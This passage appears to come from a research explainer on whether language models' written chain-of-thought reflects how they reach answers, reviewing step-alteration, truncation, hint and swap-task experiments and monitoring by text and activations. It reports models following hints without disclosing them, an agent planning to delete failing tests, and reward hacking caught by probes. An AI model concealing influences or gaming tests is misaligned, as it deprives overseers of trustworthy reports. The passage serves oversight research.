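The researchers chose these prompts because they had a good idea of what they would find, and Haiku is a small model that others have long surpassed. The cases show that a model can write steps to fit an answer, but not how often this happens. Measuring that takes tests on thousands of problems.

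### Altering one step

The most direct test alters a written step and lets the model continue. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that did this with Claude models by inserting mistakes into their reasoning, cutting it short or paraphrasing it.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a larger version, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. They took questions the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In school maths problems, they changed a number or an operation. In knowledge questions and harder reasoning problems, they changed the text, for instance by denying a true claim or confidently asserting a wrong answer.

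| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Ignored the altered step | Openly corrected it | Ended with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Only the last column is reliable. An AI judge decided whether the model had ignored a step or corrected it, and the share of these right answers judged "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the wording of the judge's instructions.

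The altered step led to a wrong answer more often on harder questions, and the kind of alteration explains little of this difference. Changes to the text of school maths problems produced wrong answers 6.5% of the time, while changes to the numbers in a hard set of arithmetic problems did so 64.5% of the time.

Jia and Mu's test cannot establish their conclusion that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning. The question is still in the context, so a model that reads a wrong number can go back and recalculate. Its recovery shows that it could answer without the altered step, but it may well have used the original one.

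The wrong answers are ambiguous too. Among the knowledge subjects, the rate ran from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts", which requires little reasoning. A model that is unsure of a fact may answer according to the text, much as it might follow a hint. Models are also more likely to get harder problems wrong for unrelated reasons. Two human annotators checked a sample of hard-reasoning answers that a simple rule had counted as following the altered step, and judged that 40% did not follow it.

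Models trained to reason at length complicate the test further. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning carried the errors through less often than Gemma did. If a model habitually checks its work, an unchanged answer after a step is altered is very weak evidence of how the model would have reached that answer without the alteration.

### Where the answer settles

Cutting the reasoning short avoids showing the model false statements. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* with three reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. They stopped each chain of thought after every sentence in turn, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its answer and confidence. They kept only problems on which the written reasoning helped.

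Confidence usually rose in one jump. In gpt-oss, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The jump came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma and 43 to 68% in gpt-oss, depending on the set of problems. The models wrote much more afterward, including sentences that appear to question or recheck the answer.

Scalena and colleagues compared the two parts by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss's solutions to competition maths problems. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

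| Share of numbers changed | Up to the jump | After the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the later sentences have little or no influence. This is probably right for most of the text after the jump, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The answer changed in 28% of cases when half of the later numbers were changed, which is not negligible. The comparison also makes the later part look less influential, because the model could still read the intact reasoning from before the jump, whereas in the other condition it had only the corrupted text.

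Calling a check useless because it changed nothing also ignores a selection effect. A check that finds no mistake doesn't change the answer. If it had found one, the model would have switched to a different final answer, and the researchers would usually have placed the jump after the check. So the checks that appear after the jump are partly selected for having found no mistake.

The sentences before the jump are better candidates for a chain. In many of the maths solutions, gpt-oss was at first confident of a different answer and later abandoned it. A model that had fixed its final answer in advance would have given that answer whenever the researchers stopped it. But the researchers had excluded problems that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, where an answer fixed in advance is most likely.

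### Hints that go unmentioned

Another test changes the prompt instead of the reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 questions with a hint about the answer. According to Anthropic, some hints were right and some wrong, and the researchers checked whether a model's output mentioned the hint when the model had used it. Jia and Mu cite the study as finding that this happened less than 20% of the time.

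An informal replication in 2026 tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, with six kinds of hint. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, and another looked like leaked grading code. Every Claude model in the replication followed some of the hints, although Anthropic had written that its newer models used such hints too rarely for the test to work.

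All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. This fits the arithmetic example. If the hint is right, a model can write a valid derivation that ends at the hinted answer and never mention the hint. Some of the gap has a more innocent cause, since the model may have solved the problem by itself on the second attempt. When the experimenters dropped every question that a model ever got right without the hint, the median gap fell to 19 points, but every model still had a gap.

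GPT-5 mentioned the hints it followed fairly often, while the GPT-5.6 models rarely did. The decline may be real, but the experimenters could read only a summary of these models' reasoning, and a summary may leave the hint out. The results also depend on the judge. On the same transcripts, a newer judge rated R1 as mentioning hints much more often than an older judge did. The replication also could not reproduce the published figures for R1.

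Hint tests measure whether the written reasoning mentions an influence, not whether the answer depends on the written steps. A model could write "the user got 400, so 17 × 24 must be 408", which discloses the hint but does not calculate the product.

### Problems too hard to do without writing

In most of these tests, the model could have answered, or at least guessed, without its written steps. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that things are different when a model needs the steps to solve the problem. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested this on 25 open models with a version of the swap task.

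Each problem had four letters in four boxes and between 2 and 24 swaps, and the model wrote out the whole row after every swap. Xin then replaced one of the rows with a different arrangement and let the model continue. If D A C B replaces B A C D and the next instruction is to swap places 1 and 2, a model that relies on the text writes A D C B, while one that has kept track internally writes A B C D. The replacement row contains the same four letters, so it doesn't look wrong. A model without an internal record would have to redo every swap from the start to recover the true order.

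| Model | Right without written steps (four or more swaps) | Answer followed the altered row | Returned to the true order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 4.3% | 17.8% | 3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.0% | 85.4% | 1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.8% | 91.3% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.9% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.9% | 85.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 72.5% | 2% |

Guessing would be right 4.2% of the time, so none of these models could do four swaps without writing out the steps. Small transformers can learn to combine swaps in pairs within a few layers, but these general-purpose models evidently had not learned to do so. With the steps written out, the largest Qwen model almost always took its answer from the altered row. This is the clearest evidence available that each step in a written chain of thought can depend on the one before it.

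Xin also concludes that larger models rely more on their steps, even among problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the altered row. The data support this only weakly. To follow an altered row, a model must also carry out the remaining swaps correctly, and small models often fail at that. Most of their answers matched neither the altered row nor the true order. A model that ignored its written steps would return to the true order, and no model did that more than 6% of the time.

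Earlier work had found that larger models often depend less on their written steps. Xin attributes this to larger models being able to solve more problems without them. The two-swap results support this explanation, since the largest Qwen model got 58% of those problems right with no written steps. An informal test of eleven models found a similar divide with hints. The models readily followed simple hints, but when they had to calculate something to use a hint, the calculation appeared in their reasoning.

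The argument also doesn't apply to problems that are too hard for a model even with writing. Haiku could not find the cosine of 23423 with or without writing, and it made up a value or worked one out from the hint. Written steps are most informative on problems that a model can solve only in writing.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that models which predict text better also reason better without written steps, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent, though it calls its measures imperfect. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December 3 statement from Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems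 without verbalising its reasoning.

Xin's largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Qwen's reasoning mode was off, so the result may not hold for a current frontier model on the same task.

### From reading to testing

Written reasoning raises the same difficulty as a recited list. An answer may come from the last step, directly from the question, or from a hint, and the text can be identical in all three cases. What the distinction between chaining and other routes offers is a way to separate them by intervention:

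1. Ask for the answer without written steps. If the model usually gets it right, it may not need the steps.
2. Replace one step with another value that does not contradict the question, and see whether the later steps and the answer change as they should.
3. Change a hint, or anything else in the prompt that ought not to matter, and see whether the steps change with it.

The third test detected that Haiku had made up its value for the cosine. The second test would have missed this if Haiku really did multiply 0.8 by 5. The third test would miss a model that recalls the right answer from training and writes suitable steps, but the first test might detect that.

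The results apply only to the model and kind of problem tested. If a model follows altered rows in 99% of swap problems, it probably solves the next swap problem by chaining too, but this is little evidence of how it reasons about a legal question. Hardly anyone could say exactly how changing one step of a legal argument should change its conclusion. The tests also require someone to see and edit the full reasoning, and the makers of several leading models show outsiders only a summary.

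### Monitoring by text and by activations

A supervisor can use written reasoning without knowing that it is a chain. If an agent writes that it will delete the failing tests, that is worth investigating whatever role the sentence played in the agent's decision. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors which read the reasoning outperform monitors which see only the actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. When the reasoning doesn't mention something, that is much weaker evidence, as the unmentioned hints show. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends investing in such monitoring alongside existing safety methods. It also asks the developers of leading models to consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor models this way, which may be fragile.

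Activations are a second source of evidence about how a model reached an answer. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. The probes are fast enough to use while the model runs, but they find only what their makers trained them to find.

Tools that turn activations into text are more open-ended. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method that had detected the planned word "rabbit" also showed that Claude sometimes represented a situation as a test without writing that it was one. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that training does not explicitly reward the descriptions for being faithful. Like written reasoning, the descriptions therefore need to be checked against the computation, and the researchers used independent methods to check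 their audit findings.

Lindsey writes that the worry about models putting less of their thinking into words makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. If a monitor's output conflicts with the written reasoning about why a model gave an answer, a supervisor can alter the relevant activations and the written reasoning in turn and see which change affects the answer.
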